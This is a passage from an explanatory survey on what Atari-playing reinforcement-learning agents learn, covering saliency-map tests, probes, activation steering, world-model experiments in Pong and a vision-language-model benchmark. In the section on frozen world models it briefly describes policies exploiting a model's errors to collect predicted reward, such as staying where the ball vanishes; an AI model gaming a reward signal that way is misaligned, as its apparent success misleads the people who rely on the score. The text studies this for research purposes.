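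The bright area in the value map suggests that the network's prediction of future points depended on that part of the wall. The map alone does not show that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. The policy map, which concerns the choice of moves, came to mark the ball and paddle during training.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested the claim on an agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C. They used ToyBox, a rebuilt set of Atari games in which a researcher can place each object freely. If the agent had learned to recognise a tunnel and aim at it, they reasoned, the bright area should follow the tunnel wherever it went. They made three kinds of change:

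- They mirrored the wall, which put the tunnel on the other side.
- They mirrored the wall, ball and paddle together, which kept their positions relative to one another.
- They shifted the bricks sideways by various distances, with the ball and paddle either in their original places or moved to the far left.

The bright area did not reliably follow the tunnel. It became fainter when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right, and mirroring the whole scene did not reproduce the original pattern on the other side. Because the brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position, the original map was not evidence that the agent had a general ability to aim at tunnels.

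However, these tests measured the map and not the agent's play. The agent might still have sent the ball towards a tunnel in a new place, or it might have learned to aim only where it usually digs. To find out, a researcher could start games with the tunnel in different places and record where the ball hits the wall.

### How often do researchers test such claims?

Atrey and colleagues also searched 90 papers for claims based on saliency maps of reinforcement learning agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. All 46 treated a bright area as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

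One of the three concerned a Ms. Pac-Man agent that seemed to have memorised its route. Annasamy and Sycara added a pellet right beside a path the agent had followed in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and continued with its usual moves. This supports their claim far better than a saliency map could.

Some of the other claims are hard to test. Atrey and colleagues give the example of a claim that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it "as an enemy". They recommend stating, for each claim, what is bright on the map, what the agent has learned as a result, and what behaviour should follow. A researcher can then change the game and check whether the behaviour occurs.

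They applied this method to two more maps, from Amidar. In the first, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. The agent might have been using the digits to keep track of where it was on a familiar route. To test this, the researchers changed only the displayed score. They reset it to zero every so often, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. They compared the first 1,000 steps of play over 50 samples for each change.

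The agent earned less after every change, usually because it died early, so the map had highlighted something that affected play. But the digits stayed about as bright on the map as before, even though some changes hurt the agent's play more than others, so their brightness was almost useless for predicting the damage. The experiment also doesn't prove that the agent used the score to find its way, because unfamiliar digits could have disrupted the network's output for some other reason.

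In the second map, enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player, as one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues measured distance and brightness over 1,000 frames and found at most a weak relationship. With blur maps, closer enemies were slightly brighter, but distance explained at most about 10 percent of the variation in brightness. When the researchers moved the enemies, even this pattern mostly disappeared. The measurements were enough, even without this experiment, to show that the researchers' impression from watching the maps was wrong.

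### Why can't a Pong map reveal the shortcut?

Two Pong agents could choose their moves differently and still produce saliency maps that mark the same objects, the ball and both paddles. An agent that plays for the right reason needs the ball's position to determine where to go and its own paddle's position to determine which way to move. It might also use the opponent's paddle to predict the next return. An agent that copies the height of the opponent's paddle might still use the ball to determine when to move.

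The map doesn't show how the network uses each object, and ordinary screens provide little help because the ball and the opponent's paddle are usually at about the same height. Suppose an agent moves towards the height

$$h = w\,h_{\text{ball}} + (1-w)\,h_{\text{opponent}}$$

When the two heights are equal, every value of *w* gives the same move. An agent with *w* = 0.9 mostly follows the ball and one with *w* = 0.1 mostly follows the opponent, but they would play equally well, and both could have a saliency map that marks the two objects.

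Comparing how bright the ball and paddle are on the map is not a reliable way to estimate *w*, because the blur affects them differently. At the centre of a patch, it removes more than 96 percent of the contrast of a ball that covers one or two pixels. A paddle is much larger and keeps more of its contrast, so its height remains easier to read. The ball could therefore be brighter on the map just because the blur removes more of it.

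A map can also miss a cue. If a network can get the height from either object, blurring one may leave its output unchanged because the other still supplies the information. The test with a frozen opponent avoids these problems because the agent's next move shows which object's height it follows.

### Maps that predicted a failure

Maps are more useful when researchers combine them with such changes. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the brightness of each object's pixels so that they could compare agents numerically instead of by eye. To make the maps, they mainly used *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which starts with the network's output, divides it among the neurons in the layer below according to their contributions, and repeats the process until it reaches the pixels.

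The researchers trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. The bricks received about 60 percent of the total saliency in DQN and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns, and about 20 percent in PPO and A2C. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their points, while the PPO and A2C agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

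The new colour was equally unfamiliar to all four algorithms, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain why only two of them failed. Three other ways of making maps also showed the heavy dependence on bricks. This is strong evidence that the maps reflected a real difference between the agents, but it does not show what DQN used the bricks for.

Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned nothing. Trained agents' saliency maps still highlighted this ball, though less than the useful one. When an agent could reach only one ball, it usually went for the useful one but sometimes chased the worthless one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change this. Because the agents had to choose between the balls, these trials gave stronger evidence of a preference than the maps alone.

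### Do agents "look" where people look?

People often describe a bright area on a map as the agent's attention, which suggests comparing it with where humans look. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared blur maps of PPO agents with the gaze of expert players in six games. The experts had played the games slowed down, which gave them time to look around.

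Agents get into situations that experts avoid, so many of the agents' screens had no matching gaze recordings. The researchers therefore trained a separate network to predict where an expert would look. On recordings not used in training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with real gaze, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relationship.

The correlation between the agents' maps and the predicted gaze rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 afterwards, and it rose along with the agents' scores. An untrained network has learned nothing about the game, so any resemblance between its map and human gaze must come from features of the picture, such as bright objects. Resemblance alone therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned about the game.

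To separate two kinds of mistake, Guo and colleagues then collected 100 screens per game from just before an agent lost a life. They left out Freeway because the agent played it almost perfectly. If the saliency map resembled human gaze less than usual, the agent had probably failed to respond to something important, which they called bad perception. If the map resembled human gaze more than usual, the agent had probably responded to the right things but chosen a bad move, which they called bad policy.

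In Montezuma's Revenge, the resemblance fell. In one example, the expert would have looked at an enemy that the agent's map did not mark. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the resemblance rose, and one map clearly marked the ghost that Pac-Man was about to run into. The Breakout agent made both kinds of mistake. In one case, its map marked the ball and the agent could still have reached it, but missed.

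The Breakout case is persuasive because a better move was available. In Ms. Pac-Man, the fatal mistake may have come much earlier, when the player entered a corridor with no way out. The saliency map might also have resembled human gaze more closely because the ghost was right beside Pac-Man. A map that always marks the area around Pac-Man will match human gaze better when a ghost is that close, even if the agent has not learned that ghosts are dangerous.

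A person also takes in a screen differently from a network, which receives all the pixels at once. She sees sharply only where she looks, but she can remember other objects or watch them from the corner of an eye. Guo and colleagues partly allowed for this by adding a second measure that penalises a map for missing places where people look, but not for marking other places.

*CR-Eyes* (2026) models how players sample the screen with their eyes. Its games unfolded differently from the recorded ones, so it also had to compare its results with predicted gaze. It found systematic differences between the model and people, who mostly looked at the centre of the screen.

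### Checking explanations on a machine with no secrets

Nobody knows what a trained network really bases its moves on, so researchers can't simply check the maps from any of these methods against the right answer. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, propose testing explanation methods on the Atari console instead, because its workings are completely known.

They rebuilt the console in software twice. Both versions exactly reproduced the memory and screen of an established emulator in all 64 games tested. Unlike an ordinary emulator, they also let researchers calculate gradients, which can show, for example, how the joystick affects each pixel. Many steps in the console are all-or-nothing, such as whether the program jumps to another instruction, so they have no useful gradient. The software runs these steps exactly during the game, but uses a smooth approximation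 of them to calculate gradients.

Maier and colleagues demonstrated the idea in Space Invaders, where pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon right. The ordinary gradient was zero for every pixel, because the cannon's position is a whole number and a tiny change in the joystick signal doesn't move it to the next column. A map based on this gradient would wrongly show that the joystick has no effect on the screen. With a smoothed position, the gradient was nonzero only at the cannon's edges. As expected, it had opposite signs for left and right and was zero for up and down.

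Anyone can see that the first answer is wrong in this case, but most networks don't allow such a check. The correction also worked partly because the researchers knew where to apply the smoothing. They have not yet used the console to rank explanation methods, and they did not study a trained agent. A method that fails on the console deserves suspicion, but one that succeeds there may still fail on a neural network, which is a very different kind of machine.

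### Explanations built from unnamed features

Another recent method replaces the picture with a list of features. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, compress the four stacked frames into 16 numbers and calculate how much each contributes to the agent's choice. They use the *Shapley value*, which comes from a method for sharing a group's earnings fairly among its members:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

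Here *N* is the set of all *n* features and *v*(*C*) is the agent's expected output when only the features in group *C* are known. The formula measures how much the output changes when feature *i* joins a group, averaged over every order in which the features could join.

This doesn't solve the problem in Pong. Suppose an agent uses only the ball's height, the opponent's paddle is always level with the ball, and the agent moves up with probability 0.9 in the current situation but 0.5 on average. Knowing either height raises the expected probability from 0.5 to 0.9, because each height can be worked out from the other, and knowing both raises it no further. The formula therefore gives each height a contribution of 0.2, even though the agent never uses the paddle's height. ReShap can make this error because it fills in unknown features according to how they occur together in play.

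Qian and colleagues also trained simple models to copy the agent's moves from the 16 features. In Ms. Pac-Man, a decision tree earned almost exactly the same reward as the PPO and DQN agents it copied. But its first split tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and nobody knows what feature 13 stands for. A person can follow the tree to the agent's next move without learning whether the agent responded to a ghost or a dot. The decision tree that exposed the Pong shortcut, by contrast, used named objects.

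In a study, 50 people worked out the tree's action from given feature values and rated how much they trusted it. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves comprehension and trust. However, the study's four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, while the published tree starts with feature 13, so the questions are hard to connect with that tree. Even perfect answers would show only that people can follow the tree. A tree can also choose the same moves as a network for different reasons, as two agents in Pong can.

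### What can a map support?

A saliency map shows only that changing a particular area of the tested screens changes that network's output. This is often enough to choose the next experiment, especially when two agents with similar scores have very different maps.

The oxygen bar in Seaquest is a good candidate for such an experiment. Nikulin and colleagues reported in 2019 that their agent's map highlighted the area around the bar as the oxygen ran low, and that the submarine then rose to refill. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the maps of agents with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9999 highlighted the bar, while the map of an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 highlighted an approaching enemy instead. This is consistent with agents responding more to oxygen when they give more weight to later reward. However, the 0.9 agent scored 15 percent more than the 0.99 agent, so a map that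 highlights the oxygen bar is not a sign of better play.

The submarine might surface after a certain time under water, whatever the oxygen bar shows. To rule this out, a researcher would still have to change the oxygen level and nothing else.

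## Do agents represent and predict the game they play?

Researchers can read many facts about a game from the activity inside a trained network, but this doesn't show that the agent uses those facts to choose its moves, and sometimes doesn't even show that it learned them. Prediction is a harder test, and several agents that play Pong almost perfectly rely on world models that predict the game badly.

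### Reading facts with a probe

A saliency map marks pixels, but it doesn't show which facts a network has extracted from them. To find out, researchers train a *probe*, a small model that reads one fact, such as the ball's position, from the network's internal activity.

Training a probe requires the right answers, and the console's 128 bytes of memory contain them. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used annotated copies of the games' program code to find out what each byte stores. They labelled 308 facts in 22 games. The 18 facts for Seaquest include the positions of the submarine and its torpedo. They trained and tested each probe in three steps:

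1. They ran a network on frames from the game and stored its activity for each frame, a list of 256 numbers, along with the correct value from memory.
2. They trained the probe on 35,000 of these frames without changing the network.
3. They tested it on 10,000 other frames.

A byte can hold any value from 0 to 255. The probe gives each value *k* a score and picks the highest:

$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

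Here *h* is the network's activity, and the probe learns $w_k$ and $b_k$. The probe can only add up weighted numbers, so it can't do much calculation of its own. With a more powerful probe, it would be harder to tell whether the network or the probe had computed the answer.

Anand and colleagues graded the probes with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a byte equals 40 in 16 test frames. The probe predicts 40 in 10 frames and is right in 8 of them. Its precision, the share of its predictions that are right, is 8/10, or 0.8. Its recall, the share of true cases it finds, is 8/16, or 0.5. The F1 score is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62.

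Most of the networks tested did not play the games. The best had learned without reward to tell whether two pictures came from successive frames or from different moments. The table shows average F1 scores on frames from random play.

| Kind of fact | Guessing the commonest value | Untrained network | Best network trained without reward | Network trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of small objects, such as balls | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
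| Position of the player's character | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Position of other objects | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives and other displays | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Other facts, such as the room number | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Displays were the easiest to read and small objects the hardest. This is a problem for studying Atari agents, because the most important object in games like Pong and Breakout is the ball, which is small.

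### Why did playing agents do worse than an untrained network?

Anand and colleagues also probed PPO agents that had trained for 50 million frames. The probes' average F1 score was 0.27, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network on the same frames. The trained agents did worse in 20 of the 22 games. The Pong agent won 21 to 0, yet its probes scored only 0.09.

An agent that wins every point must respond to the ball, so its network must contain some information about the ball despite the low score. The network may encode only the difference between the ball's height and the paddle's. If the ball is at height 80 and the paddle at 77, the agent needs to move by 3, and it needs the same move when the heights are 120 and 117. A network that keeps only the difference would therefore play well, but a probe couldn't read either height from it. The score may also be low because F1 counts a near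 miss as an error.

Researchers found something similar in Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), simple probes could read the board accurately once researchers labeled the pieces "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. So when a probe fails to find a fact, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

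The untrained network shows that a successful probe can also mislead. Its random weights produce a scrambled copy of the screen, and the screen shows where the objects are. Training for points may discard some of this information because the agent doesn't need it. Anand and colleagues call their results on playing agents preliminary.

An agent can play well even when its visual features are random. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on Pong but kept the image-processing layers at their random starting weights, so only the later layers learned. Three of these agents won by averages of 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7 points. The output of the random layers therefore contained enough information about the ball, and the agents learned to turn it into moves.

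### Changing the activity and watching the result

Researchers can test whether an agent uses a fact by changing the network's activity while keeping the screen the same. In Seaquest, they could take a screen with a full oxygen tank and a diver on board, then shift the activity in the direction that a probe associates with an empty tank. If the submarine surfaces, the agent probably uses information about its oxygen level. They would also need to try shifts of the same size in random directions, because any large enough disturbance might make the submarine surface.

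Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, ran a test of this kind on the world models of two agents, IRIS and DIAMOND, but not on their policies. Zhang scored the probes' position estimates with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For the ball's position in Pong, R² was 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. For the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, it was 0.85 and 0.81. Probes could read the paddle and score in Breakout almost perfectly, but they could also do so from the raw pixels. The ball is better evidence of what the models learned, because probes failed to read its position from raw pixels or from a model with random weights.

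Zhang then shifted the activity *h* of one IRIS layer in Breakout along a probe's direction *ŵ*:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat{w}$$

The model's predictions changed more as the shift α grew, with a correlation of 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these facts. However, larger shifts in almost any direction would tend to change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The test, which Zhang calls a coarse intervention, also measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

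Even a shift with the right effect may not recreate what the network normally does. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) shifted the activity of two language models to make them give a chosen answer. The shifts that worked were 26 and 77 times as large as the typical change between natural inputs, and shifts of a natural size did very little. In an Atari agent, researchers should therefore check that a shift is no larger than the difference in activity between real screens with full and empty tanks.

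*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes a better-controlled test, though the agents had memory and the setting wasn't Atari. An agent usually took about 250 steps to settle into successful behaviour, but only about 50 when the researchers gave it the memory state of an agent that had already settled. When they scrambled only the parts of that state they had identified as important, the agent again took about 250 steps. This is strong evidence that those parts held what the agent needed to settle faster.

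Norton tested the Pong agents by switching units off. In the three agents with random image features, only 5, 7 and 11 of the 64 units in the next layer were active, and switching those off made the agents lose 21 to 0. That result was almost inevitable, because the remaining units passed on very little. In agents that trained all their layers, all 64 units were active, so the test removed the entire layer. It is more informative that the agents with random features played well with so few active units. Agents of this kind used about 20 active units in Breakout and 42 in Space Invaders, which have more objects to keep track of.

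Knowing that a unit is necessary doesn't tell us what it does. Maier and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience methods, including switching parts off, to the type of processor used in the Atari console. The results looked meaningful but did not reveal how the processor was organised.

Probes also require researchers to guess in advance which facts matter. A *sparse autoencoder* avoids this by converting a network's activity into a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then reconstructing the original activity from them. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied one to an agent that plays a non-Atari game. The autoencoder's training also rewarded features that could be used to predict the agent's action scores, so that the features would be relevant to behaviour. Researchers still have to work out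 what each feature stands for and test whether changing it changes the agent's moves.

### Learning to play inside a learned game

A network that represents the ball's position may still be unable to predict where the ball will go. DQN never has to predict this, since its value estimates forecast reward, not what will appear on the screen. Other agents make such predictions with a world model, like the one the Seaquest shield used to look ahead. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers many kinds of model and that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of its environment.

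DreamerV3, one of the best-known agents of this type, repeats four steps:

1. It plays the real game and stores the screens, actions and rewards.
2. It trains the world model on this stored play. The model compresses each screen into a compact state, then uses that state and an action to predict the next state, the reward and whether the game continues. It also learns to redraw the screen from the state.
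3. The model generates imagined play, with the policy choosing the actions.
4. The policy learns from the predicted rewards, and the cycle starts again.

A policy that can practise in a learned model of the game needs much less real play. DreamerV3's policy learns directly from its model's compact states. DIAMOND's policy learns from pictures, each of which its model generates by starting with noise and removing it in stages.

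MuZero also plans with a learned model, but this model learns to predict only rewards, values and the policy's choices, not the screen. It could leave out any object that doesn't affect those predictions.

### New policies in frozen Pong models

If an agent learned to play inside its world model, we might expect a new agent to learn there too. Lu and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with five agents. They trained each agent on Pong in the usual way, with 100,000 steps of real play. They then froze its world model and trained a new policy from scratch inside it, using the agent's own learning method. The new policy had no contact with the real game until the final test of 20 games.

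The table shows the average margin in those games, where −21 is the worst possible result. It also gives one example of an error that each model made when a separately trained PPO policy chose the actions.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy | Example of an error in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | The ball disappears |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | The player's paddle disappears |
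| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | The ball and paddle interact wrongly |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | The ball reverses for no reason |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | The paddle does not respond correctly to actions |

Four of the original policies were excellent players, while DreamerV3's lost more points than it won. All five new policies lost badly. Play looked consistent when the original policies acted in their own models, so the errors became obvious only when a different player took over.

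Lu and colleagues extended the comparison to 26 games for every agent except DIAMOND, which would have needed over two weeks of computing per game. The new policy scored lower in 22 games for TWISTER and Simulus, 23 for DreamerV3 and all 26 for STORM.

These counts combine very different results. In Freeway, the new Simulus policy scored 30.8 against the original's 31.6, so it had learned almost everything it needed from the model. In Kangaroo, it scored 0 against the original's 8,220. STORM's new policies scored exactly 0 in 13 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns over 10,000 points. A policy that does much worse than random has probably settled on a useless action. This could happen if the model doesn't respond properly to actions, because the policy then can't learn which ones help.

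Each agent and policy had only one training run, so small differences such as the one in Freeway could be due to chance. The drop in Pong is much harder to attribute to chance, because it appeared in all five agents and exceeded 29 points in four of them.

However, a low score doesn't prove that a model gets most of the game wrong. The new policy learns whatever brings predicted reward, so it can exploit a single error repeatedly. For example, if the ball vanishes in the model whenever the paddle is near the top, the policy may learn to stay there because it never loses a point. That policy would do very badly in the real game. The frozen reward models in the experiment by Ibarz and colleagues failed for much the same reason.

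### Can a bad model still train a good player?

Lu and colleagues suggest that the model works mainly as a local source of extra data. It only has to generate useful practice close to the agent's current play. If the policy starts to exploit an error, it will soon lose points in the real game. Those losses become new training data that can correct the model's error, unless the model is frozen.

To test the explanation, they froze each model partway through training but let the agent continue to play the real game and update its policy. They stopped every run at one and a half times the normal training length. These are the final margins in Pong:

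| Agent | Model frozen at half the normal length | Frozen at three quarters | Frozen at the normal length | Never frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.0 |
| DIAMOND | 16.2 | 14.5 | 11.4 | 20.8 |
| TWISTER | 19.2 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 21.0 |
| Simulus | 20.5 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 14.8 |
| STORM | −7.2 | 11.6 | 20.0 | 20.4 |

The results only partly support the explanation. Freezing the model ruined DreamerV3 and hurt DIAMOND and TWISTER, but it improved Simulus. If agents depend on constant corrections, freezing the model earlier should also do more damage, because the agent goes longer without them. Only STORM shows that pattern, and DIAMOND shows the opposite.

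Earlier work on MuZero also supports the idea of a local model. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 20 agents on Breakout and others on two simpler tasks. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual rewards. The models were less accurate for policies that differed more from the one that had collected the training data. MuZero's planning partly avoids this problem because its policy steers the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more reliable.

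### What extra training on the ball changed

The balls in Pong may vanish because they are so small. The models work with pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, so a ball that covers two pixels makes up about 0.05 percent of the picture. A model that leaves it out still gets nearly every pixel right.

Lu and colleagues therefore added a penalty for errors in the ball's region alone:

$$L_{\text{ball}} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} (\text{true}_i - \text{model}_i)^2$$

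Here *B* is the set of pixels the ball covers and |*B*| is the number of those pixels, so the penalty is the average squared error over the ball. If no ball is visible, the penalty is zero. Averaging keeps the ball's small size from reducing the penalty.

They trained each model with and without the penalty on the same 100,000 steps of recorded play, with three training runs of each. They then froze each model and trained a new policy on the pictures it generated. All five models used the same policy-learning method here, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier tables.

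| Model | Without the ball penalty | With the ball penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 |

Four models improved, which is good evidence that poor learning about the ball was part of the problem. Even the best policy still lost on average, so there were other problems too. STORM didn't improve, as we would expect if its main fault was its response to actions.

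The gains are probably somewhat exaggerated, because Lu and colleagues tried three strengths of the penalty for each model and reported the one with the highest score. The wrong strength could lower the score, as when DIAMOND fell to −20.8 with the strongest penalty. The recorded play also mattered a lot. Without any penalty, Simulus's score rose from −16.8 to 1.0 when they used play recorded by STORM instead of DIAMOND. The method also works only if someone already knows that the ball is important and can mark it on the screen.

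### What does a poor predictor behind a good player say about understanding?

DIAMOND shows that a world model can represent a game's current state much better than it predicts later ones. Zhang's probes could read the ball's position in Pong almost perfectly from DIAMOND's world model, but a new policy trained in the DIAMOND model that Lu and colleagues froze didn't learn to play well. The two models were trained separately, so the comparison is indirect. The results are still compatible, since a model can encode where the ball is now and make mistakes about what happens several steps later.

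The failures also don't show that the original policies were playing blindly. A policy is a separate network from the world model and can learn to return the ball without being able to simulate an entire rally. But the results do show that we can't infer from a 20-point win that an agent contains a reliable simulation of Pong, even if it has a part designed to be one.

There is a theoretical argument that capable agents must contain accurate models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue many different goals, each consisting of up to *n* subgoals in sequence. An agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If an action leads to a certain result with probability *P*, they prove that one can recover an estimate of *P* from the agent's choices with an error of at most

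$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals and observes which it pursues. A competent agent pursues the more achievable one, so its choices across many such pairs reveal how probable events are. If an event has a probability of 50 percent, the choices of an optimal agent that can handle 51 subgoals reveal that probability to within 10 percentage points. But no useful model can be recovered from an agent that is competent only at goals it must reach with its next action.

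This doesn't conflict with the Pong results, because an ordinary Atari agent has one goal, a high score, and can't be given another. It needs to represent only what affects the score in the situations its own play leads to. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, can't observe everything or are somewhat less general. But the theorem still concerns agents that can perform a variety of tasks.

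An agent most needs a reliable model when the game changes. A model that accurately predicts the ball's path under unfamiliar conditions would give a Pong agent what it needs to beat an opponent whose paddle freezes, but a model that is accurate only near the agent's usual play might not. Lu and colleagues didn't test their agents on altered games, so we don't know whether those with better models would also adapt better.

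A world model lets researchers test whether an agent has learned a hidden mechanic without waiting for the agent to act on it. In Seaquest, a researcher could start the model from a screen with almost no oxygen, keep the submarine under water and see whether the model predicts an explosion when the oxygen runs out. In the same scene with a full tank, the model should predict a later explosion, and if the submarine surfaces with a diver, it should predict none. If the model passed these tests but the agent still let the oxygen run out in the real game, the agent would have learned the oxygen rule without using it.

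## How do players who know the rules differ from agents that learn from points?

A person who knows the rules of Seaquest can surface before the submarine's oxygen runs out on her first attempt, and explain why she did. An agent that learns from points may lose many submarines before it surfaces reliably, and it can't explain why it surfaces. Language models, a third kind of player, can read and repeat the rules, but in a recent test they mostly played worse than agents trained on a single game.

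### How quickly people learn

*Playing Atari Ball Games with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calculates that DQN's usual 200 million frames amount to about 924 hours of play, almost 500 times as much as the human player in the comparison had. That person therefore practised for just under two hours.

*Human learning in Atari* (Tsividis, 2017) studied people who had even less practice. It recruited 127 people online, and each played one unfamiliar game: Frostbite, Venture, Amidar or Stargunner. They had to play for at least 15 minutes and could double their $2 payment by scoring well, so they were rewarded for scoring points, as agents are. Before they started, they were told only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar. People can learn to play such games well in minutes, while the best agents of the time needed hundreds of hours. DQN played for 924 hours, about 3,700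 times the 15-minute minimum.

These players didn't know the rules, but they had a lot of other knowledge to help them work the rules out. They could guess, for example, that someone hopping across ice should stay out of the water. In another experiment, researchers altered a video game so that players could no longer rely on some of their general knowledge, and the time people took to finish it rose from 2 minutes to over 20. To play efficiently, people needed to assume that objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike.

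A manual should help most with rules that players would otherwise learn through damaging mistakes. For example, a player who has read that surfacing without a diver loses a life can avoid doing so from the start.

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) applied a similar idea to machines in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. Their agent builds a theory of the game and uses it to explore and plan, instead of learning only which actions tend to bring points.

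### Can an agent pursue a new goal in Frostbite?

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) argues that people also learn something different from what agents learn. A person who has learned the igloo-building game Frostbite can immediately pursue a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, and can explain the game to someone else. Deep networks learn over thousands of games and can still pursue only the goal they were trained on.

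Getting the lowest score is one of the easier goals for DQN, because a researcher could make it choose the action with the lowest value estimate instead of the highest. When the player stands at the edge of a floe, that action would probably be jumping into the water, which ends a life and keeps the score down. This wouldn't work for a goal such as finishing the igloo with exactly 300 points, or catching all the bonus fish before building anything, because DQN predicts only future reward and doesn't predict fish, igloo blocks or time separately.

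One objection is that the comparison is unfair, because people bring years of experience to the game and the network starts with random weights. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* accepts that people and networks are solving different tasks, but argues that machines meant to learn like people should face the human task, which is to use rich prior knowledge to solve a new problem quickly. This is a good answer for someone building such machines, but it is less helpful for finding out what DQN learned from Frostbite, because much of what people know about the game didn't come from playing it.

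Another reply is that DQN's failure to pursue a new goal doesn't show that it lacks the necessary knowledge, because it has no input for receiving one. A researcher could test whether it has that knowledge by freezing most of a trained network and training only its last layer on a new reward, such as one point per fish. If it learned much faster than a network with random early layers, the original training must have produced something useful for the new goal. This result is quite possible, since DQN networks trained on one mode of a game can learn another mode faster than new networks do.

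People can also adapt when the game changes but the goal stays the same. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues found that most of their human players improved in simplified games. This comparison avoids the problem of giving an agent a new goal, but people still benefit from prior knowledge.

### Turning a manual into rewards

Researchers can give an agent some of this knowledge by using the game's manual. In the 2019 work on ball games, they divided Tennis and Pong into subtasks based on the user manuals. *Read and Reap the Rewards* uses a program to do the reading:

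1. One module extracts and summarises the relevant information from the manual that the game's developers published.
2. A second module uses this information to evaluate contacts between the player's character and other objects.
3. When the program detects such a contact during play, it gives the agent an extra reward.

The agent itself uses A2C and never reads the manual. The manual's advice reaches it only as extra reward.

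This could help with the half of the oxygen rule that is harder for DQN, picking up a diver in advance. If the manual led the program to reward contact with divers, the agent would get a reward as soon as it picked one up, instead of a heavily discounted benefit later.

The other half is harder to express as a reward for contact. Surfacing saves the submarine if it carries a diver, but otherwise the player loses a life. The second module would therefore have to evaluate the whole situation, including what the submarine carries, not only the two things that touch.

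An agent trained this way might also fetch divers only because doing so earns points, just as an agent might fetch the key in Montezuma's Revenge only for its points.

### Giving the rules to a vision-language model

A vision-language model can read the rules directly. Fu and colleagues tested such models on 20 Atari games in their benchmark, AtariBench. Each prompt contains the objective, the controls, the current picture, the last three turns, and up to three earlier turns in which the model scored or lost a life. The model writes a short thought and then chooses one to ten actions. The game pauses meanwhile, so a slow model isn't at a disadvantage.

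Each vision-language model played every game ten times for 30 seconds. For 16 of the games, Fu and colleagues also tested publicly available agents, each trained on a single game with a form of PPO. These agents ranked first in 14 of the 16. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the vision-language models.

The comparison is between specialists and generalists, since each agent had practised its one game extensively. It is still informative, because the models' failures had little to do with the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model that served as a judge, examined 300 turns by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It found 106 failures:

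| Main cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Misjudging how something moves or where it will go | 41 |
| Choosing or carrying out the wrong action | 27 |
| Misjudging where things are relative to one another | 19 |
| Missing or misidentifying an object | 15 |
| Exploring poorly | 3 |
| Misunderstanding the task or its rules | 1 |

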